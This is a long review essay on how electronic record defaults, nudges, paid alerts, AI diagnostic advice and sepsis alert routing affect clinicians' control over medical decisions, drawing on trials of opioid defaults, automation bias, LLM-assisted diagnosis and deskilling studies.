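Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, examined 3,264 prescriptions for a common opioid at two Philadelphia emergency departments. In the old electronic record, clinicians had to enter the number of tablets. The new one, introduced in 2015, offered 10 tablets first and 20 second, and clinicians could edit either or look up other options. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, but the mean number of tablets did not change. Clinicians wrote fewer prescriptions for 11 to 20 tablets and for under 10. The drop in prescriptions for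 under 10 suggests that some patients got more tablets than their doctor would otherwise have typed, even though the default was meant to reduce opioid use.

The look-up screen had its own default of 28 tablets. Among prescriptions for more than 20 tablets, the share for exactly 28 rose from 4% before the change to half afterwards. Clinicians who reached that screen had passed over 10 and 20, so they were evidently thinking about the quantity. They probably accepted 28 because it was easy or looked like the standard amount. However, the departments replaced the whole record system at the same time, and other differences between the two systems may have contributed.

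Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues ran a stronger test at two emergency departments in California. According to NEJM Journal Watch, every four weeks for 20 weeks they randomly assigned each department a default of 5, 10, 15 or no tablets. They also measured prescribing for eight weeks before and after under the usual defaults, which were 12 tablets at one department and 20 at the other. Physician's Weekly (2020) reports that, across 104 professionals and 4,320 prescriptions, clinicians prescribed 0.19 more tablets for each extra tablet in the default. Lowering the default from 20 to 5 would remove about three tablets from the average prescription (15 × 0.19 = 2.85). The lower default led to fewer tablets in 8 of 15 comparisons between settings.

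An average of 0.19 could mean that clinicians accept the default number with little thought in about a fifth of prescriptions and decide the rest entirely themselves. It could also mean that every prescription is influenced slightly, moving about a fifth of the way towards the default. The jump at exactly 10 tablets in Philadelphia fits the first explanation better.

A smaller first prescription doesn't guarantee that patients take fewer opioids. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a randomized trial with 21,331 patients at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments. A 10-tablet default raised the share of small prescriptions by 7.6 percentage points, but the total amount of opioids prescribed over the following 30 days did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial may have been too small to detect such a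 difference.

### Leaving the field blank

A hospital that doesn't want to steer clinicians can remove the default quantity and make them enter one. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, compared the four months before and after one emergency department did this for its most prescribed opioid, and found that prescribing fell. But Delgado and colleagues cite an emergency department where quantities rose after it removed a 15-tablet default.

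These results don't necessarily conflict. When the field is blank, clinicians return to the amount they would have prescribed anyway, which is less than the old default in some departments and more in others. Both results come from before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could also explain them.

Active choice, in which clinicians enter the quantity without a suggested default, gives them more control over it but adds a small task to every order. A doctor who had to enter every dose, route and time by hand would soon do so from habit, with little more thought than accepting a default takes.

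Asking clinicians to make an active choice can still steer them. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023), a trial registration, describes a plan for six University of Pennsylvania hospitals. For inpatients at high risk of dying within six months, the electronic health record would nudge clinicians either to provide palliative care themselves or to consult specialists. Clinicians would have more say over how patients get palliative care than they would with an automatic order, but because both options lead to palliative care, the prompt would still steer them toward providing it.

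Placing an option at the top of a list is a gentler form of steering, and it can fail. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) follows up on a trial in outpatient clinics that tested six tools for older adults with diabetes, including a medication list with the recommended drugs first. A pilot at two clinics had improved adherence to the guideline by about 5 percentage points, but the full trial found no effect.

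### What clinicians felt

There is very little evidence on how clinicians feel about defaults. The hospital studies above measured what clinicians ordered, and the researchers mostly inferred their feelings from those orders. Courtright concludes in Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care* that the default was "generally acceptable to clinicians". The National Institute on Aging draws a similar conclusion because clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders.

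Like an override rate, a cancellation rate leaves out doctors who disagreed with an order but let it stand, perhaps to avoid a conversation with a colleague. When the podcast's hosts asked about a qualitative study of what the teams thought, Courtright said several further studies were under way or planned but didn't describe one on this question.

Interviews about other kinds of nudge are easier to find than interviews about defaults. *A qualitative analysis on the implementation of a nudge intervention* (2025) concerns surgeons at 19 California hospitals who received monthly emails if they often prescribed more opioids than recommended. Opinions about these emails may not apply to defaults, because an email that compares a surgeon with colleagues openly tries to change the surgeon's behaviour, whereas a default can change it without being noticed.

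In *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* (2025), physicians worried about nudging patients in ways that aren't transparent, and one warned of "making the patient's decision for them". They were most concerned when the right course is unclear, and one gave palliative care decisions as an example. It would be useful to know whether these physicians object when hospital software nudges them about palliative care.

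### Does a default preserve autonomy if clinicians can change it?

Several of these researchers say that it does. Delgado and colleagues write that defaults can change prescribing "while still preserving clinician autonomy". Montoy makes the same point in Medical Xpress' *Opioid prescriptions affected by computer settings* (2020). In *Provider comments*, nudges leave autonomy unrestricted because clinicians can override them. All three mean an individual clinician's control over a decision, not the standing of the profession, and they treat it as following from the design. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

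1. Clinicians control a decision if they can still choose every option that they could choose before.
2. A default removes no options, and clinicians can easily change it.
3. Therefore, clinicians who work with a default still control the decision.

Montoy adds that every health record in the country already has default settings for opioids. This suggests the argument that some default is unavoidable, so the hospital may as well pick a good one. That holds for palliative care, where patients either get a consultation unless someone cancels it or, as in usual care, don't get one unless someone asks. It doesn't hold for tablet quantities, because a hospital can leave the field blank, as the Philadelphia departments did before 2015. Even an unavoidable default could leave a clinician with little control.

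The weak point is the first premise, which treats control as a matter of which options exist. Actual control also depends on information, time and the consequences of refusing. *"Nudge" in the clinical consultation* describes a similar gap for patients, between "nominal" and "effective" freedom of choice. The gap matters more with some defaults than with others.

According to the trial registration, UCSF's *EMR Defaults to Nudge Opioid Prescribing*, Montoy's team changed the default opioid quantities without announcing it, and clinicians didn't know about the study. The quantity was on the screen and clinicians could change it, but a doctor who was used to seeing 12 and signed without looking could have prescribed 5 without deciding to.

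A doctor who signs a default order without looking at the quantity may still have a view about it. If the doctor would have typed 6 but signed for 10, and would want to correct the order on hearing about it, the default kept that view from affecting the prescription. A doctor who would be equally happy with 5 or 12 loses nothing. A hospital could find out how often defaults override doctors' views by showing doctors a sample of their own recent default orders and asking whether they would change any.

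Hospitals can announce a new default. *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) evaluated an announced reduction at an academic emergency department. But some research designs rely on subtle defaults. *Addressing 'hard-to-fund' research questions in bowel research* (2026) proposes that Britain's National Health Service compare treatments by randomly changing which one the health record lists first or preselects. It describes these nudges as "often non-apparent" and counts a nudge as stronger the less often people override it. Such a trial may do no medical harm if nobody knows which treatment is better. But the design works best when few clinicians override the default, so their freedom to do so can't be much of a safeguard.

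If changing a default takes six clicks, a doctor who knows about it and disagrees with it may still leave it in place. The effort won't stop a doctor from replacing a drug that would harm the patient, but it may well stop one who would prefer 8 tablets to 10, since the difference for that patient is small and other patients are waiting. Clinicians therefore lose control of minor choices first, and these add up across thousands of prescriptions. A sensible limit is Halpern's standard for the palliative care order, under which opting out should take no more effort than opting in would have taken.

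### Defaults that make money

A default can also serve the hospital's finances, often alongside medical aims. Halpern said that Courtright's trial measured length of stay because hospitals' business case for palliative care rested on shorter stays. A financial motive doesn't by itself reduce a doctor's control, since a doctor who knew about it could still judge whether a particular patient needed a consultation.

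WFAE's *Doctors Allege For-Profit Owner Of Two Local Hospitals Committed Medicare Fraud* (2014) reports that two emergency doctors in North Carolina sued Health Management Associates, an American hospital chain. They alleged that its software automatically ordered expensive batteries of tests based on a patient's initial complaint, usually before a doctor had seen the patient. G2 Intelligence's *Government intervenes in eight lawsuits against national hospital chain* adds that, according to the legal complaint, doctors often tried to change or cancel the tests after seeing the patient. In another lawsuit, Meyer and Cowling's *Complaint* (2011) alleged that the company tracked how many tests each doctor ordered and made continued employment depend on following the testing protocols.

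The company denied the allegations. Its lawyer said that doctors had designed and reviewed the protocols, and that these helped ensure physicians didn't miss standard tests. In 2018 the company agreed to pay over $260 million to resolve criminal charges and civil claims. The Department of Justice's *Two Charlotte Area Hospitals Among $260 Million Global Settlement* lists unnecessary admissions, payments for referrals and inflated facility fees, but not the automatic test orders, so the settlement doesn't establish that the defaults were improper.

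If the allegations were true, though, they would be a clear counterexample to the first premise. These doctors knew about the default, disagreed with it and had a way to cancel the tests, but they lacked control because they could lose their jobs for cancelling.

The case of Practice Fusion, a health-record software company, is better established, but it involved a drug company paying for an alert in outpatient software, not a hospital default. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. The manufacturer paid nearly $1 million, and its marketing department helped design the alert. Practice Fusion also settled civil claims about thirteen other sponsored arrangements, but those claims remain allegations.

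Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) describes an alert that encouraged doctors to assess a patient's pain. If the score was above a certain level, a drop-down menu offered treatments, including "Opioid Therapy" and options that did not involve opioids. Nothing was preselected, so in form this was closer to an active choice than to a default.

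Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, estimated the alert's effect by comparing 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed with physicians in the same areas and specialties who used other record software. While the alert ran, from mid-2016 to spring 2019, the Practice Fusion physicians made 5.9% more Medicare claims for long-acting opioids, the type the manufacturer sold, than the comparison group, or about 0.8 extra claims per physician each year. Their use of short-acting opioids did not increase.

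The gap widened to 11.6% in 2019–2021, after the company removed the alert. Long-acting opioid prescriptions fell in both groups, but less among the physicians who had used Practice Fusion. The gap persisted among physicians who had new patients because they had moved or changed employer, which suggests that the alert had changed their habits. The study wasn't randomized and didn't record which physicians saw or followed the alert, but the two groups had similar trends before the alert began, which makes the comparison more credible.

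These physicians still had all their options and could see the menu, but they didn't know that an opioid company had paid for one of the items on it. Anyone who took the menu as neutral medical advice was relying on a paid endorsement. Li and Zhou found that the lasting effect was significantly smaller in states where the 2020 settlement drew more public attention, while state limits on opioid prescribing made little difference.

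## Whether the clinician or the system judges first

A default reaches clinicians before they have chosen an order. Timing is also an issue for diagnostic advice, which can arrive before, during or after clinicians try to work out what is wrong themselves.

In an AI-first workflow, the clinician reads the system's assessment before giving their own. In a clinician-first workflow, the clinician records a judgment, sees the system's assessment, and can then revise. In a concurrent workflow, the clinician receives the system's advice while still gathering information, as when software marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based version, in which suggestions appeared while the doctor was talking to the patient.

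The clinician has the final say in all three workflows, but only the clinician-first workflow guarantees that they form an opinion without the system's influence. It also shows whether they disagreed with the advice, which override logs don't record.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea a person encounters, even when later evidence points elsewhere. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output too readily because it came from a system, regardless of when it arrives. An AI-first workflow exposes clinicians to both. A clinician-first workflow protects them from anchoring on the AI, but they can still anchor on their own first guess.

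*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the errors that automation bias causes into two types. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, such as by treating a pneumonia that the AI wrongly suggested. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt, such as by never considering a blood clot in the lung because it wasn't on the AI's list.

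Either bias is hard to notice in oneself. Skitka and colleagues, whom *Black Box Warning* quotes, argued from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information". A doctor who stops looking doesn't find the evidence against the AI's answer, so the case seems clear. The doctor also can't compare the decision with the one they would have made without the AI. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and presumably few of them felt they were deferring to a machine.

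Bias also increases when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Explanations from the system do not reliably reduce this bias, since they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Much of the early evidence comes from studies of radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

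That experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, and did not vary whether the clinician or the system judged first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) did, comparing two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but its help improved their diagnoses only marginally because they too often followed it when it was wrong. The two workflows took about the same time. Both experiments predate current AI, and neither took place in routine hospital care.

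### Seventy physicians, two orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the order in which physicians and a language model judge a case. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they recruited 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 of them still in training. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then combine its assessment with the physician's, show where the two agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

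Twenty-seven physicians worked AI-first, pasting the case into the system and reading its diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own answers. The other 43 first wrote answers using medical references and search engines but no AI. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or changed their answers. Their initial answers also served as the baseline for physicians using conventional resources. Physician graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source.

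| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives a score of 90% for AI alone, but the results give 87%. The abstract probably rounds the median of 89.5% mentioned in the discussion, while the 87% appears to be a mean, like the other scores. The mean is the fairer comparison. By either figure, the AI alone did not score significantly higher than physicians who used it.

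Physicians scored significantly higher with AI than with conventional resources, whether they or the AI judged first. The gap of three percentage points between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten. On "clinically actionable decisions" (the final diagnosis and next steps), the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16). Those decisions were worth four points per case, so the difference is about a third of a point. This was also one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory.

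Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that physicians reason better when they see the AI's answer first. The AI was usually right about these cases, so anyone who stayed close to its answers would have scored well. Anchoring on a source that is usually right improves average performance but leads to errors when the source is wrong.

When clinicians judged a case first and then saw the AI's assessment, their scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12, and stayed the same in the rest. Some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the case. The trial can't rule this out because it had no group that revised its answers without AI.

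### The AI can anchor too

In the clinician-first workflow, the AI's analysis often resembled what the physician had just written, although it was meant to be independent. The designers had instructed the system to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but physicians submitted the case and their answers together.

Everett and colleagues took a small random sample of 58 encounters, drawn from two of the six cases and split equally between the workflows, and counted how often the AI's own list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. When the AI had already received those diagnoses, its list included all three in 14 of 29 encounters (48%). In the AI-first encounters, where it hadn't received them, its list included all three initial diagnoses of a physician from the other group in only one of 29 (3%). Complete overlap on next steps was also more common when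 the AI went second (52% against 24%).

At least 95% of the physicians in each group said they would use the system in their daily work, and 96% of the AI-first group and 97% of the AI-second group said that seeing its recommendations increased their confidence in their diagnoses. These physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, so many of them probably already liked the technology. None of the reported questions was about control over decisions.

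The confidence of the AI-second group is the more worrying result. A physician who asks for a second opinion and hears their own three diagnoses will naturally feel surer of them, even though the repetition adds no evidence. Because the physician judged first and kept the final decision, they may well feel in control. But actual control depends partly on information, and the physician overestimates how much they have.

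Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran 61 published hospital cases through 21 configurations of eight newer models, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning attached. No clinicians took part in these simulations. When the attached reasoning came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly by repeating it. When the reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average.

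The models varied widely around that average. GPT-4o, an older model, dropped by 29.8 points, while one setting of Gemini 3 Pro didn't drop at all. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without extended reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Of the suggested next steps that expert raters thought could lead to a death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. A hospital that chooses a cheaper or faster setting may therefore unknowingly get a model that is more likely to agree with clinicians when they are wrong.

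Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered much of the lost accuracy. A simpler precaution would be to have the system analyse the patient's record and save its answer before it receives the clinician's view. The clinician would also record a judgment before seeing the system's answer. Neither judgment could then anchor the other, though in a real hospital the record soon fills with clinicians' opinions.

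### When the advice is wrong on purpose

The AI in Everett's trial was mostly right, so the results provide little evidence of how physicians cope with its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which researchers deliberately introduced errors. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained errors.

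Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss was about 28 points per case.

These physicians had about as much formal freedom as any design can give. The advice was optional, they could use other resources, and they had been trained to distrust it. The trial measured their diagnoses, not how free they felt, but it shows that letting physicians ignore advice does little to protect them when the advice sounds convincing.

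The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Other experiments suggest it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations made participants less accurate than without aid, as they did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Real systems should be wrong much less than half the time, which would reduce the total harm, but clinicians who rarely see an error may be less prepared for one.

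Nobody tested whether recording a diagnosis first would have helped the Pakistani physicians. A written diagnosis would at least have made any conflict with the AI visible, and a doctor who notices one has a reason to look again. But doctors can also give up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, as the 12 cases with lower scores in Everett's trial suggest.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a newer trial, tested a different remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus a numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models produced the ratings. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6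 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who didn't.

This system leaves doubtful advice on the screen with a warning to be careful, whereas another system might withhold it. The abstract describes this as a way to "preserve clinical judgment", and a red light may have made physicians think harder about the case. But they may also have just believed the light, and so deferred to three models instead of one. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing some physicians a wrong traffic light.

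### What a protected first judgment costs

If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, a workflow that protects the clinician's first judgment could be protecting mistakes. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) gives this objection its best support so far. The study used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

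| Share of lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available, and was statistically significant at the first two points. Newer models have since replaced o1, and the lead is probably larger now.

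Both physicians compared with the AI were specialists in internal medicine, although headlines said it had beaten emergency doctors. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects that emergency physicians have far more practice at diagnosing patients from very little information. That criticism is fair, and the gap at triage might be smaller in a test against them. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them.

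An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that the sample contained only patients whom the hospital went on to admit, so the results can't show how the model would do with people who could safely go home. It also reports that the model's input at the two later points included the treating doctors' notes and reasoning, which means a clinician had, in effect, judged first. A hospital that put the AI first would not have those notes, so only the triage result comes close to an AI-first workflow, and even there the input included a nurse's presumptive diagnosis.

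Even taken at face value, the triage figures don't imply that clinicians should defer to the AI. Suppose a clinician is right for 55% of patients and the AI for 67%, each gives one answer, and their mistakes are unrelated. Patients then divide as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 37% | 18% |
| Clinician wrong | 30% | 15% |

A clinician who always follows the AI is right 67% of the time. One who forms an independent view and always recognises the better answer is right 85% of the time, but recognising it is hard. For 48% of patients, either the clinician or the AI is right, but not both. The clinician has to pick the right answer in about 62% of those cases (30 / 48) to match the AI alone. Picking at random would give about 61% accuracy overall, which is worse than always following the AI.

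In practice, the clinician and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same patients, because some patients are hard for everyone, so the possible gain is smaller than in this example. It is smaller still if the AI repeats the clinician's judgment. But the example does show that a clinician's first judgment has value only if it is independent of the AI's and the clinician can tell when to keep it.

Clinicians haven't been very good at working with AI so far. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which reports the trial that prompted Everett's, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored higher than they did. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. The article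 attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithms even after being told that they are more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. A clinician-first workflow could make this worse by giving experts a written answer to defend.

Many of these comparisons favour the AI, however, because everything relevant is in the text. The doctor whose patient once reacted badly to nitrofurantoin knows something that a system can't find in the record. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, notes that emergency care also involves examining patients, coordinating a team and taking responsibility for the outcome.

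Everett's trial gives the most direct estimate of the effect of having clinicians judge first. Physicians who did so scored three points lower overall, though no difference is still plausible, and 8.9 points lower on actionable decisions. Some of this loss may come from the AI echoing physicians' first answers rather than from physicians' attachment to them. If so, hospitals could recover that part by having the AI analyze the case without seeing the physician's answer. To test this, a trial would need a third group, in which physicians commit to an answer that the AI never sees.

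Physicians in the clinician-first group also took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a doctor with thirty patients, an extra 57 seconds each would add up to almost half an hour. In a busy emergency department, doctors might type the first plausible diagnosis just to get to the AI's answer. They would then have a first judgment on file, which might help them in front of a jury, even though they had put little thought into it.

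Requiring clinicians to judge first would make sense where they often know things that aren't in the record, or where a wrong answer from the AI would be hard to detect later. The case for showing the AI's answer immediately is stronger when a patient may be having a stroke, or where the AI has proved much more accurate than the staff on duty.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Clinicians need skill to pick the better answer, and they may lose that skill if they rarely work without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. They examined colonoscopies done without AI on 1,443 patients in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

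The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors had become used to AI, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for factors including the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the participating doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates.

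Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. The study compared two periods retrospectively, so busier schedules or differences between patients that the adjustment missed could have contributed. The larger fall at the better centres might partly be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon calls the study the first with real-world data that "might potentially indicate" a loss of skill from AI in colonoscopy.

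However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, as its title suggests, interprets the results of a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues as a sign that doctors learn from the software. Learning and deskilling could both occur, since a doctor may learn from the AI what subtle polyps look like and also search less carefully when it is off.

Adenoma detection dropped within three months in the Polish study, which suggests a change in attention more than a loss of knowledge. Doctors who have done thousands of procedures are unlikely to forget so quickly what an adenoma looks like, but they could easily get used to waiting for the software to mark it. If so, the skill might return quickly with practice, though the study did not test this.

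The study also measured only one of the skills that control requires. Doctors who search less carefully will make errors of omission, missing adenomas that the AI also misses. They may still be able to judge that a spot the AI has marked is harmless. A doctor could therefore keep overriding the AI's false alarms, and feel in control, while becoming less able to notice adenomas the AI misses.

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Having clinicians judge first might be one such safeguard, because it makes them practise unaided diagnosis on every case, but no study has yet followed clinicians long enough to find out whether those who judge first keep more of their skill. In colonoscopy, the AI marks the image as the doctor looks at it, so the nearest equivalent would be to switch the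 software off for some procedures and compare detection rates. The hospital would also learn how well its doctors would manage if the system failed.

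## Who receives the advice, who may decline it and who can change the tool

A doctor who dismisses a warfarin warning can also write the order it concerns. Sepsis alerts often reach people who can't order treatment, so the same alert can leave a nurse with much less control than a doctor.

When software flags an emergency patient as likely to have sepsis, the usual response is a "bundle" of tests and treatments, such as blood cultures, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which staff try to complete within a few hours. The hospital can send the alert to the bedside nurse with a treatment protocol attached, to the doctor who can order the bundle, or to a remote team that checks the alert before anyone near the patient sees it.

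### The nurse at the bedside

The computer system at Dignity Health in Henderson, Nevada, flagged a newly arrived emergency room patient for sepsis. The hospital's protocol required the nurse, Adam Hart, to give a large dose of fluids immediately, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. But the patient was on dialysis, and failing kidneys can't clear that much fluid. Hart objected, and a supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a slower infusion only after a doctor stepped in.

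The protocol let Hart start treatment without waiting for a doctor, which makes sense for a condition that can kill within hours. But it only authorized him to follow it. To give less fluid, he needed someone else to agree, whereas a doctor with the same alert could have ordered less without asking anyone. For him the alert worked much like a hard stop, although nothing on the screen blocked him. This is one nurse's account, and it doesn't show how many patients got fluids sooner because of the protocol.

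Nurses could once decline an alert less formally. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* concerns a British early-warning score that hospitals first used on paper. Researchers have documented ward staff "censoring" paper alerts, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. An electronic record that calculates the score and sends the alert automatically removes much of that discretion and the mistakes it allowed.

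Nurses have more control over their response when an alert doesn't require a particular treatment. CHARTwatch, a Canadian system, warns staff on medical wards that a patient may be deteriorating. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, notes that bedside nurses and charge nurses, who run the ward during a shift, used its risk information for monitoring and for assigning patients to nurses. They usually make these decisions without a doctor's order, so they can also decide that the risk information doesn't warrant a change.

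### The doctor who can order treatment

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which issues alerts for possible sepsis. The doctor decides whether to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Nurses can see the whole page and have their own section for assessments, but they can't place orders from it.

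For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. Physicians said an alert might make them think of another diagnosis, but they distinguished this from "swaying" them. They said they would rely on their own judgment if they disagreed with an alert. Many pointed out that they, unlike the software, could see and examine the patient.

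Perceived control was high in these interviews, and usage data from five hospitals suggest that clinicians also exercised control in practice. TREWS generated 31,591 alerts over two years, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. They confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the evaluated alerts, so they were evidently willing to disagree with the system.

Nurses liked TREWS too, but for other reasons. It helped them decide which patients to see next and get sick patients seen by a doctor sooner. But a nurse who thinks a doctor has wrongly dismissed an alert can't order the antibiotics and has to persuade the doctor to do it.

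The study's conditions favoured positive answers about control. TREWS had just replaced a rule-based pop-up that one physician called "irritating" because it kept prompting doctors to repeat a blood test after they had ruled out sepsis. Some of the researchers had developed TREWS, and the study's listed affiliations include Bayesian Health, the company that sells it. Even so, several clinicians worried that regulators might use such systems to standardize care even when the clinician disagrees. That would put doctors in much the same position as Hart.

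### The team that screens alerts first

Duke University Hospital sent its sepsis predictions to a third party, the rapid response nurses, whose main job is to help with patients who suddenly get worse. Sendak and colleagues describe how the hospital's leaders assembled clinicians, statisticians and engineers in 2016 to build the tool, Sepsis Watch. Every hour, its deep-learning model predicted which emergency patients would meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. The nurses watched these predictions remotely on a tablet. When a patient's card turned red (high risk) or black (criteria met), the nurse read the chart and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. If the attending agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse made sure that staff completed the bundle.

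Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven attendings in early 2019. The nurses had discretion over what reached the doctor and when. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided phoning just before a shift change, and sometimes waited for more results before calling. Waiting used up some of the time that the early warning was supposed to gain.

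The nurses had no such discretion over treatment. One said of the doctors, "If they tell me that they're not worried about sepsis, I don't disagree". Another thought that urging antibiotics on a doctor who barely knew her "wouldn't go down too well". Both were working from a chart without seeing the patient, so deferring was often reasonable. But a nurse with grounds to disagree would have had little support.

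The attendings kept the final decision, but it no longer felt entirely private. One attending pictured "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down and waiting to call. Nurses recalled that at first some doctors asked whether the calls were about lawsuits, and feared being sued if they declined treatment and the patient turned out to have sepsis. Doctors found the calls disruptive, but said that a person got their attention where they would have ignored a pop-up. A phone call spares doctors many false alarms, but it is harder to decline than a message on a screen because a colleague knows about the refusal.

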